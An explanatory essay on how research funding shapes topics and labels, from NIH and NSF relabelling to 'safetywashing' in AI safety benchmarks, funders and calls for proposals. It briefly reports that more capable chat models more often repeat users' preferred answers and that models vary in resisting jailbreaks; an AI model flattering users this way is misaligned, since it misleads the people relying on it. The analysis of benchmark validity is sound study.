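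Unlike those two studies, *Selling science* (2015) covers scientists who apply for grants. It examines nanotechnology grants that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American funder of university research, awarded from 1976 to 2005. Its results suggest that applicants did best when they balanced fitting in with standing out, and breadth with focus. This is evidence about which proposals attracted money, but it does not show how many of the scientists changed their research to get it.

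### What it costs to change the subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to move biomedical researchers to a different subject. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also issues calls that set aside money for particular subjects. Myers studied which scientists responded to these calls and modelled their decision as a trade-off between the money available, the expected number of competitors and how far the call's subject was from their earlier work.

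To measure that distance, Myers used an algorithm that scores the similarity of two documents, a and b:

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, a) = λ(j, a) / √f(j)

Here λ(j, a) depends on how often topic j occurs in document a, and f(j) is how common the topic is across all documents. Sharing a rare topic therefore raises the score more than sharing a common one, so two papers about the Zika virus would count as closer than two papers that only mention infection.

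Scientists needed four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. Myers illustrates this distance with two possible next projects for a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a closely related project, while testing a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in that species would be an average one. An abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

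Even a small change of research topic is difficult, partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have specialised knowledge, and many have strong preferences about what they work on. Money attracted applicants, but similarity to their earlier work mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

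Relabelling is attractive because changing subject is expensive. Suppose a call for proposals offers a virologist 50 percent more than they could expect elsewhere. The extra money is too little to pay for a new research programme, but it easily justifies spending a week rewriting a proposal in the language of the call. A machine-learning laboratory would face a similar choice over a grant labelled AI safety.

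Myers did not measure relabelling, and his algorithm compares words, so it could mistake relabelling for a change of subject. If some applicants only borrowed the vocabulary of a call, getting a scientist to change subject probably takes more than a fourfold increase in funding. NIH had some protection against relabelling because it convened a separate panel of reviewers for each call. The amount needed may also depend on the subject. NIH staff told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics were often ones that scientists had neglected. A fashionable field might attract people for less money.

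### Changes in wording and changes in the work

*Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) divides those responses into four kinds: changing the funding environment, finding ways to acquire money, finding ways to use it, and adapting the content of the research. For example, a chemist who adds "nano" to a title to win a grant is acquiring money, while one who starts to study smaller particles is adapting the research. Laudel argues that all four eventually affect the research, so a scientist who meant only to change the wording may still have to run an experiment promised in the proposal.

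In interviews, many scientists say they feel pushed to change their work as well as how they describe it. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers, who described considerable pressure to adapt their research as competition grew and funders concentrated on fewer specialties. They differed widely in how much they thought the pressure had affected their choice of problems. Scientists may not be good judges of this, since few would like to admit choosing a problem for the money.

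In 2003 members of Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and the agency received a list of more than 250 grants. NIH reviewed them all and cancelled none. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a survey by the sociologist Joanna Kempner of scientists whose grants were reviewed. Although these scientists had kept their grants, about half had removed "red flag" words from later titles and abstracts, often on the advice of NIH staff, and 17 percent had dropped studies. Rewording was therefore about three times as common as dropping studies.

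### When "climate change" became a liability

Scientists who can easily add a favoured word to a proposal can presumably also remove one that has fallen out of favour. American climate researchers have had reason to do so under both Trump administrations. NPR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* (2017) reported a sharp drop in NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or summary, and a slight rise in alternative terms such as "extreme weather". WBUR, the Boston station that carried the story, put the 2017 drop at 40 percent.

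The later fall was larger. In an analysis that Government Executive (2026) republished, the news site Grist counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025. That is a drop of 83 percent, although the article gives 77 percent. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose again.

These counts do not separate climate research that scientists renamed from climate research they stopped doing. NSF awarded 20 percent fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Eos. A cut of that size spread evenly over all subjects would account for only about a quarter of the fall in the counts. But Grist reports that NSF staff also approved fewer climate projects, and nobody knows how many they would have approved under another name.

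The counts also don't show who changed the words. In 2017, after the Department of Energy had approved a study of how salt marshes store carbon, someone wrote to the lead scientist asking for "global warming" and "climate change" to be removed from the abstract, according to Inside Climate News' *Energy Dept. Asks Scientists to Remove ‘Climate Change’ from Grant Proposal*. NASA edited its own documents, replacing the "transition to low-carbon propulsion" in its 2016 aeronautics plan with "alternative propulsion and energy" in the 2017 plan. Aerospace America reports that both plans had the same target for cutting emissions.

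Individual cases show more clearly that the same work can carry different labels. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that proposals obviously about climate change got through easily if they avoided the phrase. In late 2024 his team applied to NSF for a study of Midwestern farming and promised to consult a diverse group of farmers. After the change of government, NSF asked the team to say "all American farmers" instead, and approved the grant.

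Grist also describes a Department of Agriculture project to grow plants without soil. A scientist there said that the project had little to do with climate change and that staff had labelled it as climate research only to satisfy the Biden administration. The next administration cancelled everything with the climate label, including this project. This is a direct account of relabelling, but it comes from one anonymous source.

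Adding "climate" to an unrelated project also differs from what Ford did. A study of carbon in salt marshes is still about the climate if its abstract never mentions the word, so a scientist can remove the word without saying anything false. To add it to a project on growing plants without soil, a scientist has to make a doubtful claim and hope that nobody challenges it. Researchers therefore probably could not have added the term to unrelated work as easily as they dropped it.

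### Following the same grants from year to year

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with word counts by comparing two versions of the same grant. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study of 1,967 NIH grants with abstracts from both 2024 and 2025. Words that news organisations had listed as politically sensitive, including "climate change", "gender" and "women", disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. A change in which projects NIH funded cannot explain this, because the projects were the same.

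Xie and colleagues studied how such edits affected the official record. In March 2025, NIH told its staff to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion from awards that did not support such activities. NIH uses software to sort awards into spending categories based on their text. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category. Only 15.7 percent stayed when the summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group, even though the projects kept their funding.

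To find out whether these projects had belonged in the category, reviewers examined a random sample of 50 that had lost the label, mixed with projects that had kept it, without knowing which were which. They judged that 42 of the 50 had met NIH's definition the year before.

NIH's published spending on minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in one year. Xie and colleagues analysed a narrower set of awards and found that about a fifth of the net fall in that set came from continuing projects that lost the category after such an edit. A reader of the official totals would mistake the whole fall for a decline in research.

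Some of that fifth may have been a real change. When reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 edited projects, they found that 49 had altered a stated aim and 20 had changed only the wording. Clinical trial records give a partial check, since NIH's review did not cover them. Among trials linked to summaries that had dropped a group's name, 4.5 percent ended early, compared with 2.5 percent where the summary was unchanged, but the difference could be due to chance. Trials linked to edited summaries were also more likely to stop naming the group in their eligibility rules, but the numbers were too small to be conclusive.

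The deleted names had been informative. In new awards with suitable trial data, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the grant's title named Black populations than when the grant did not name them. Other terms may have been less informative. Xie and colleagues found at least one of 235 terms that NIH later used for screening in 6.4 percent of new awards in 2015 and 15.8 percent in 2024. The same investigators used the terms more over time, which suggests that much of the growth came from a change in how scientists wrote proposals.

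Rewording did not protect everyone. NIH terminated 46.7 percent of awards naming sexual and gender minorities after January 2025, compared with 4.8 percent of all awards, although it may have reinstated most of them. Xie and colleagues think officials objected to the population itself, in which case a synonym would not have helped.

Economists seem to have changed what they study as well as the words they use. For *Science under Threat?* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. They compared economists at American universities that rely heavily on federal research money with those at universities that rely on it less. After lists of flagged words became public in early 2025, papers from the first group became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. About half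 of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned those topics.

The result was similar when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, so some economists were probably avoiding subjects that no grant agency had asked them to drop. This is consistent with Myers, because economists can often change topic without buying equipment, and leaving a subject takes less effort than becoming competent in a new one.

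Rewording a proposal is also getting easier. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool that screens grant applications for flagged terms, so universities don't have to search for them by hand. A similar tool could just as easily suggest favoured words to add.

### Whether a loose label can build a field

Some scholars think funders benefit from loose labels. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) argues that terms such as "nanotechnology" and "sustainability research" help raise money for new fields, which can then become productive in their own right. The terms also press scientists to consider whether their work is relevant to what the field has promised. A chemist who joined a nanotechnology programme for the money might, after a few years among physicists and engineers, start on a problem that none of them would have chosen alone.

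Rip and Voß support this by tracing how the two terms emerged and took hold. This history makes the argument plausible, but it cannot show what the same scientists would have done with ordinary grants. A funder would also have to count the money that went to people who adopted the label but never did the intended work.

Myers's research is relevant to part of the argument, although NIH's calls were much more specific than "nanotechnology". He found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost of redirecting them. But the effect on what they studied may not last. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) reports that the 2018 version of Myers's paper found that the grants raised publications by 16 to 24 percent, but that many recipients went back to their earlier interests when the money ran out. This is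 weak evidence because Dinerstein's article is a secondhand summary from an advocacy group. Nanotechnology programmes also lasted much longer than a typical four-year NIH award, which gave newcomers more time to settle. A funder could test the argument by checking what its grantees publish a few years after their grants end.

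## Safety benchmarks that reward general capability

Funders of AI safety research can ask applicants for a benchmark score as well as a proposal. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, contains school maths problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Safety benchmarks are designed to measure qualities such as honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. A higher score is harder to invent than a written claim about safety. But if the score also rises whenever a laboratory builds a more capable model, the laboratory can win a safety grant with its ordinary capability research.

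Benchmarks already matter outside research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 studies critical of benchmarks, points out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including the rules for identifying general-purpose models with systemic risks. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score well on a single benchmark.

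### From a forum post to a measurement

In his July 2022 forum post *Safetywashing*, Adam Scholl proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look better for the environment than they are. He expected that as alignment research attracted more money and attention, more people would misleadingly present their projects as helpful to it. His example was a new company that planned to train language models to operate other software, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl may have popularised the word rather than invented it, since one reader remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

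Scholl's post named the practice but gave no way to measure it. In a comment, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks recommended a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk from AI. Another reader expected people to treat it as a formality, because almost any AI paper has some far-fetched benefit for safety. A defender of the questionnaire replied that critics can at least challenge a specific written claim, and suggested requiring it from anyone who wants AI safety funding.

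Two years later Hendrycks co-authored *Safetywashing*, the study of benchmarks led by Richard Ren and Steven Basart. *Safetywashing* applies the word to techniques that pass for safety research but improve a model's safety no more than its other qualities. This definition does not depend on anyone's motives, and it lets researchers partly test whether a technique deserves the safety label rather than only argue about it.

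### A capability score for each model

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common sense. They did the same for 27 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

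They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The weights form the first principal component, PC₁, and tests that tend to rise and fall with the others get more weight. The capability score of model i is

Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 71 percent of the variation among chat models and 78 percent among base models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on most of the others.

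Finally, the researchers reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The researchers also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the computing power used to train the models.

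The table shows how this works for four invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.70 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.32 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.06 | 42 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 2.08 | 60 | 50 |

Model D is 1.34 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 1.60 above average in maths. With only two tests that tend to rise together, PC₁ gives both the same weight, 1/√2, so D's capability score is (1.34 + 1.60)/√2 = 2.08. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's correlation without ties is

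ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For resistance to attacks they add up to 14, so ρ = −0.4. If the pattern holds, A's developer could expect a much better truthfulness score just from building a model as capable as D, but would have no reason to expect better resistance to attacks.

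Four models are far too few for a real study, because two random rankings of them would have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

Ren and colleagues used the average correlation among the capability tests, about 0.68, as their standard for a high correlation, and treated anything below 0.4 as low. A safety benchmark with a correlation near 0.68 is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The table gives their main results for chat models. The calibration results use the correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, instead of the capability score.

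| Area | Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench | Quality of replies, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' replies | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Behaviour in text-based adventure games | −0.50 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
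| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Oversight of advanced AI | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Oversight of advanced AI | QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| Calibration | Brier score | Accuracy and calibration together | 0.96 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Robustness | ANLI | Language questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
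| Robustness | Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Common American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 |

The study concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Its main results for language models cover 20 measures, if WMDP counts as one. Nine of these had a correlation with capability above 0.6, and one more was above 0.4. The share depends on which benchmarks the researchers picked, and they left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as research on hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Because it is a share of benchmarks, it doesn't show what proportion of safety research or funding is affected.

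Including GPQA and QuALITY is debatable. Researchers use these datasets to study whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. These experiments compare ways of supervising a model, so a supervision method could be useful even if the model's own score on the same questions measures only capability. But as Ren and colleagues observe, many projects in the area have aimed to improve answers to maths and other questions, which is hard to tell apart from capability research.

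### How the scoring rule changes the answer

The name of a safety area was a poor guide to whether its benchmarks tracked general capability. Both ANLI and the jailbreak tests concern robustness, for example, but only ANLI ranked models much as a capability test would. In ethics, the high correlation came from a test of moral knowledge and the negative ones from tests of behaviour. The distinction is plausible, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark.

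Even with the same questions, a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how answers are scored. TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. When models wrote their own answers and another model judged only whether they were true, the correlation with capability was 0.33. It rose to 0.73 when answers also had to be informative. A model can avoid saying anything false by declining to comment, so knowledge matters less when only truth is judged.

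The two calibration measures show exactly how capability can enter a score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent confident. If c is the model's stated confidence and a(c) is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is an average of two terms:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as a good model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time, while another assigns 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. A laboratory could therefore report a much lower Brier score as an improvement in "calibration" without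 making its model any better at estimating how likely its answers are to be right.

RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term, so it avoids this problem in principle. Ren and colleagues report a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20 on MMLU, but in their appendix they report 0.48 on a test of physical common sense and 0.39 on a medical test. The measure is clearly better than the Brier score, though less independent of capability than the MMLU result suggests.

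### When greater capability lowers the score

The test's design makes the strong negative correlation for dangerous knowledge almost inevitable. WMDP tests models on biology, chemistry and computer security, and correct answers lower a model's score. A model that has learned more science will usually have learned more dangerous science too, unless its developer removes the dangerous knowledge.

Sycophancy is harder to explain. More capable chat models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to want, and the correlation among base models was almost as strong, at −0.66. Perhaps better models are better at predicting what the user wants, but the correlation alone can't show this.

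More capable models tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks written by people, but the correlation was much weaker among chat models (−0.31) than among base models (−0.79). A base model has not learned to refuse, so a more capable one may be better at following a harmful request. The difference suggests that these correlations depend on how developers train their models as well as on the benchmark.

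If a benchmark's scores are negatively correlated with general capability, a funder who rewards high scores is protected from paying for ordinary capability gains, because these would lower the score. But researchers could game the benchmark by making the model less useful. A model that knows almost nothing does well on WMDP, and one that refuses every request does well on a test of refusing harmful ones. The funder would therefore also have to check that the model remained useful.

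### What a grant tied to a benchmark pays for

Suppose a foundation offers money to any laboratory that makes its model more truthful, as measured by TruthfulQA. The laboratory with the training-efficiency project uses its savings to train a larger model on more text, as it had already planned, and the score rises. It can now show the foundation a real improvement on a well-known safety benchmark. Buying more computing power would probably have raised the score enough without the efficiency software, since the benchmark's correlation with training compute was 0.83.

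In the earlier model of relabelling, a safety benchmark that correlates strongly with general capability lowers the cost of disguise, c′(x), because the laboratory's normal work also produces evidence of safety. Rerunning the test wouldn't help an inspector much, because the score would be the same. Similarly, the certification tests for refined coal could be genuine without showing what happened at the power plant.

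Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one reason for safety-washing, alongside public relations and the habit of trusting famous safety researchers. They give no data on grants, and nobody has measured how much safety funding depends on benchmark scores like these. Their clearest case comes from company publicity. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Accuracy on the clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

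A funder can reduce the problem by asking for a comparison that holds capability constant. In the four-model example, suppose a team raises B's truthfulness score from 45 to 60 while its knowledge and maths scores remain at 50 and 40. This is much better evidence of safety research than D's score of 60. Many technical projects could provide such a comparison, because they test a new method on an existing model.

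### What a correlation across models cannot show

A high correlation doesn't mean that any particular project was capability research under another name. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not see which work had raised each score. A training method that makes a given model more truthful is still safety research, even though larger models also score well on TruthfulQA. Similarly, the Brier score is misleading for comparing different models but can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model.

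The correlation might come partly from successful safety research. One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by the study's co-authors about their results, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from all their best models, WMDP scores could rise with capability. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show causation and may not hold for other models.

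The sample partly addresses this objection. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5, so differences among them probably come more from scale than from new safety methods. However, eight models this similar provide less evidence than eight from separate developers would.

Critics can also reply that a property matters for safety whether or not it improves with scale. For example, a medical assistant should not repeat common misconceptions. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* does not deny this, but advises safety researchers to leave such problems to capability researchers, who will work on them anyway. Under the earlier cost formula, a grant for this work would mostly pay for baseline spending.

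This is good advice if the benchmark captures the dangerous part of the problem and the improvement arrives in time, but neither is certain. A model could make a statement that it has learned is false, and TruthfulQA might not detect this. The post acknowledges that a benchmark may fail to capture how a safety property diverges from capability. It also notes that TruthfulQA scores seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models, and predicts that performance on sycophancy may come to improve with capability too. If so, a funder that relied on old correlations would choose the wrong problems.

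A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is useful. A test that ranked models by the length of their names would probably have a low correlation too. Ren and colleagues say that their results for bias do not establish the quality of the bias tests.

"Safetywashing" draws a more controversial conclusion about alignment theory, which tries to work out from general arguments how advanced AI systems might go wrong. The paper calls the theory a counterproductive guide to research on today's models, because plausible arguments failed to predict which benchmark scores would rise with general capability. There is good evidence of that failure, but weaker evidence on whether the theory correctly identifies dangers in future systems, which few of these benchmarks are designed to test.

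### Recommendations and replies

Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability and try to keep that correlation low. They also ask companies not to claim progress on safety unless safety has improved more than capability alone would predict. In their post, they limit this advice to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. A test that shows a company when its model can help make a weapon may be valuable even if it measures only capability.

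They have little faith in informal rules such as comparing methods on the same model. Early research on whether image classifiers could handle blurred or damaged pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. The rule has lasted better in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Unlike a research community, a funder can make the comparison a condition of payment.

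One reader replied to the recommendations that a correlation is the wrong quantity to report. If four increasingly capable models scored 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 on a benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but no laboratory could impress a funder with a gain of 0.1. The reader suggested looking at how much the score rises with capability, or at least how much it varies between models. A co-author largely agreed, and said the team had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for all benchmarks.

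A benchmark's designer could also lower the reported correlation by including many weaker models with extensive safety training. A shared list of models would make this harder, provided someone kept it up to date.

### Newer tests of the same idea

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and the others were all clearly less capable than GPT-4o, which the researchers scored separately, so the paper's figures are historical. The closest later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for its main analysis. It grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, then checked whether those in the same group ranked models similarly.

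Model rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks were more closely related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to rankings on other safety benchmarks in the same group. The relation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse. The main findings were similar for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released afterwards, which suggests that the overlap with capability persists in models newer than those Ren's team tested.

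The later study also supports the concern about BBQ. An ambiguous BBQ question might say that Maria and John both go to the gym, then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both mistakes lower the accuracy score equally. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

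Among benchmarks with the same stated purpose, such as measuring bias, refusal or recognition of unsafe content, correlations between scores were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, because bias against women in hiring and racial stereotypes in stories may be separate problems. But if a grant requires only "an improvement on a bias benchmark", the recipient can try several and report whichever score improved.

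Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings of models, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure different things. A laboratory might therefore improve several safety scores by learning which answers such judges score highly.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which can use software to carry out tasks. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

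F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

R-Judge's correlation with capability also depended on which score was used. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. The latter correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. A correlation between two of the safety benchmarks also went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. Designers who follow Ren's advice to report a correlation will need to test many models, because a correlation based on only a few may mean very little.

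Some newer benchmarks seem largely independent of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents behave dangerously, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their Chatbot Arena ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet did well on both measures. However, the comparison treats Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of capability, whereas Ren's team had counted them as an alignment benchmark.

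A funder would still need to know whether a higher score means less harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only known risks with prepared questions. About 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

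Pass rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic language. The rates differ by less than three percentage points, but hateful requests are more common, so the estimated number of failures is about 1 per 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. A grant that paid the same for each percentage point would not account for how common the requests are or how much harm each failure does.

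Small gains may also be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. A laboratory can run a noisy test several times and submit its best score without doing any safety research, so a funder would do better to have someone outside the laboratory run the test.

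## Grants for AI safety research and the disputed boundary

Funders of AI safety research usually read proposals, ask about the applicants, and decide whether the work counts as safety research, rather than paying by benchmark score. But experienced safety researchers disagree about which projects count, so even a careful funder can pay for work that others would call capability research.

### Who pays for safety research

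Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists $409 million for 2025, though $85 million of that came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The table gives estimates for some of the larger funders, taken from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which was current on 1 November. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

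| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Governments also fund AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, according to its *Funded projects*. In the United States, two federal agencies offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

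Companies often give computing power instead of cash. Nvidia has promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines, an AI developer, offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting models. If a laboratory already planned to buy the service, such credits still free up its money for other uses.

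Much more money may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could then give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports a similar projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, of roughly $40 billion a year in extra American philanthropy. Both figures cover giving in general rather than AI safety alone, but 2 percent of $40 billion would be $800 million, almost as much as Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

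### What three calls for proposals accept

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas, such as whether models pretend to share their developers' aims during training. The funder would consider other topics but gave priority to those listed. It described two concerns: capable AI agents with goals nobody gave them, and safety methods that fail once AI far exceeds human ability. Applicants might have to connect their proposals "to these motivations".

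In a second call that year, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better tests of what AI systems can do. New tests had to measure abilities "directly relevant to plausible threat models" for a global catastrophe. A looser part of the call covered research on "understanding capabilities and evaluation broadly", provided the results could carry over to dangerous abilities.

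Thinking Machines drew the widest boundary. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several topics but calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". The company invites anyone whose safety project would go faster with more credits to apply, including people who would have done the project anyway.

The training-efficiency project from the opening example would fare differently under each call. It matches none of the first call's 21 areas, and the laboratory would struggle to connect cheaper training with either danger. Under the second call, the laboratory could truthfully offer to study how the choice of training text affects a model's abilities. This would help forecasters, but also anyone training a model. The third call is for software that finds hazardous training data, and the laboratory's software already drops some abusive text. However, Thinking Machines says the strongest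 test is whether filtering reduces a model's hazardous abilities. The laboratory would need to run that experiment, and it might find no reduction.

A precise funding call may still admit work that was already under way. ARIA wants mathematical languages for describing the world and stating what a safe AI system must do, so that computers can check proofs of safety. It has funded projects such as "Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI" and "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets". ARIA deliberately recruited experts in this kind of mathematics, so the "safe AI" label can be accurate even if they merely added it to their existing interests, as some chemists did with "nano". The titles don't show whether the money produced extra research.

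### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and later made chatbots more useful. People compare two outputs from a model and choose the better one. Researchers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score r that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers output a to output b is

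P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the chance is 73 percent. Finally, the researchers adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher.

In 2017, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described an influential version of training AI systems with human feedback. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons of its behaviour, which took a person less than an hour. The safety argument was that people often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system but can recognise it when they see it.

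OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, released later that year.

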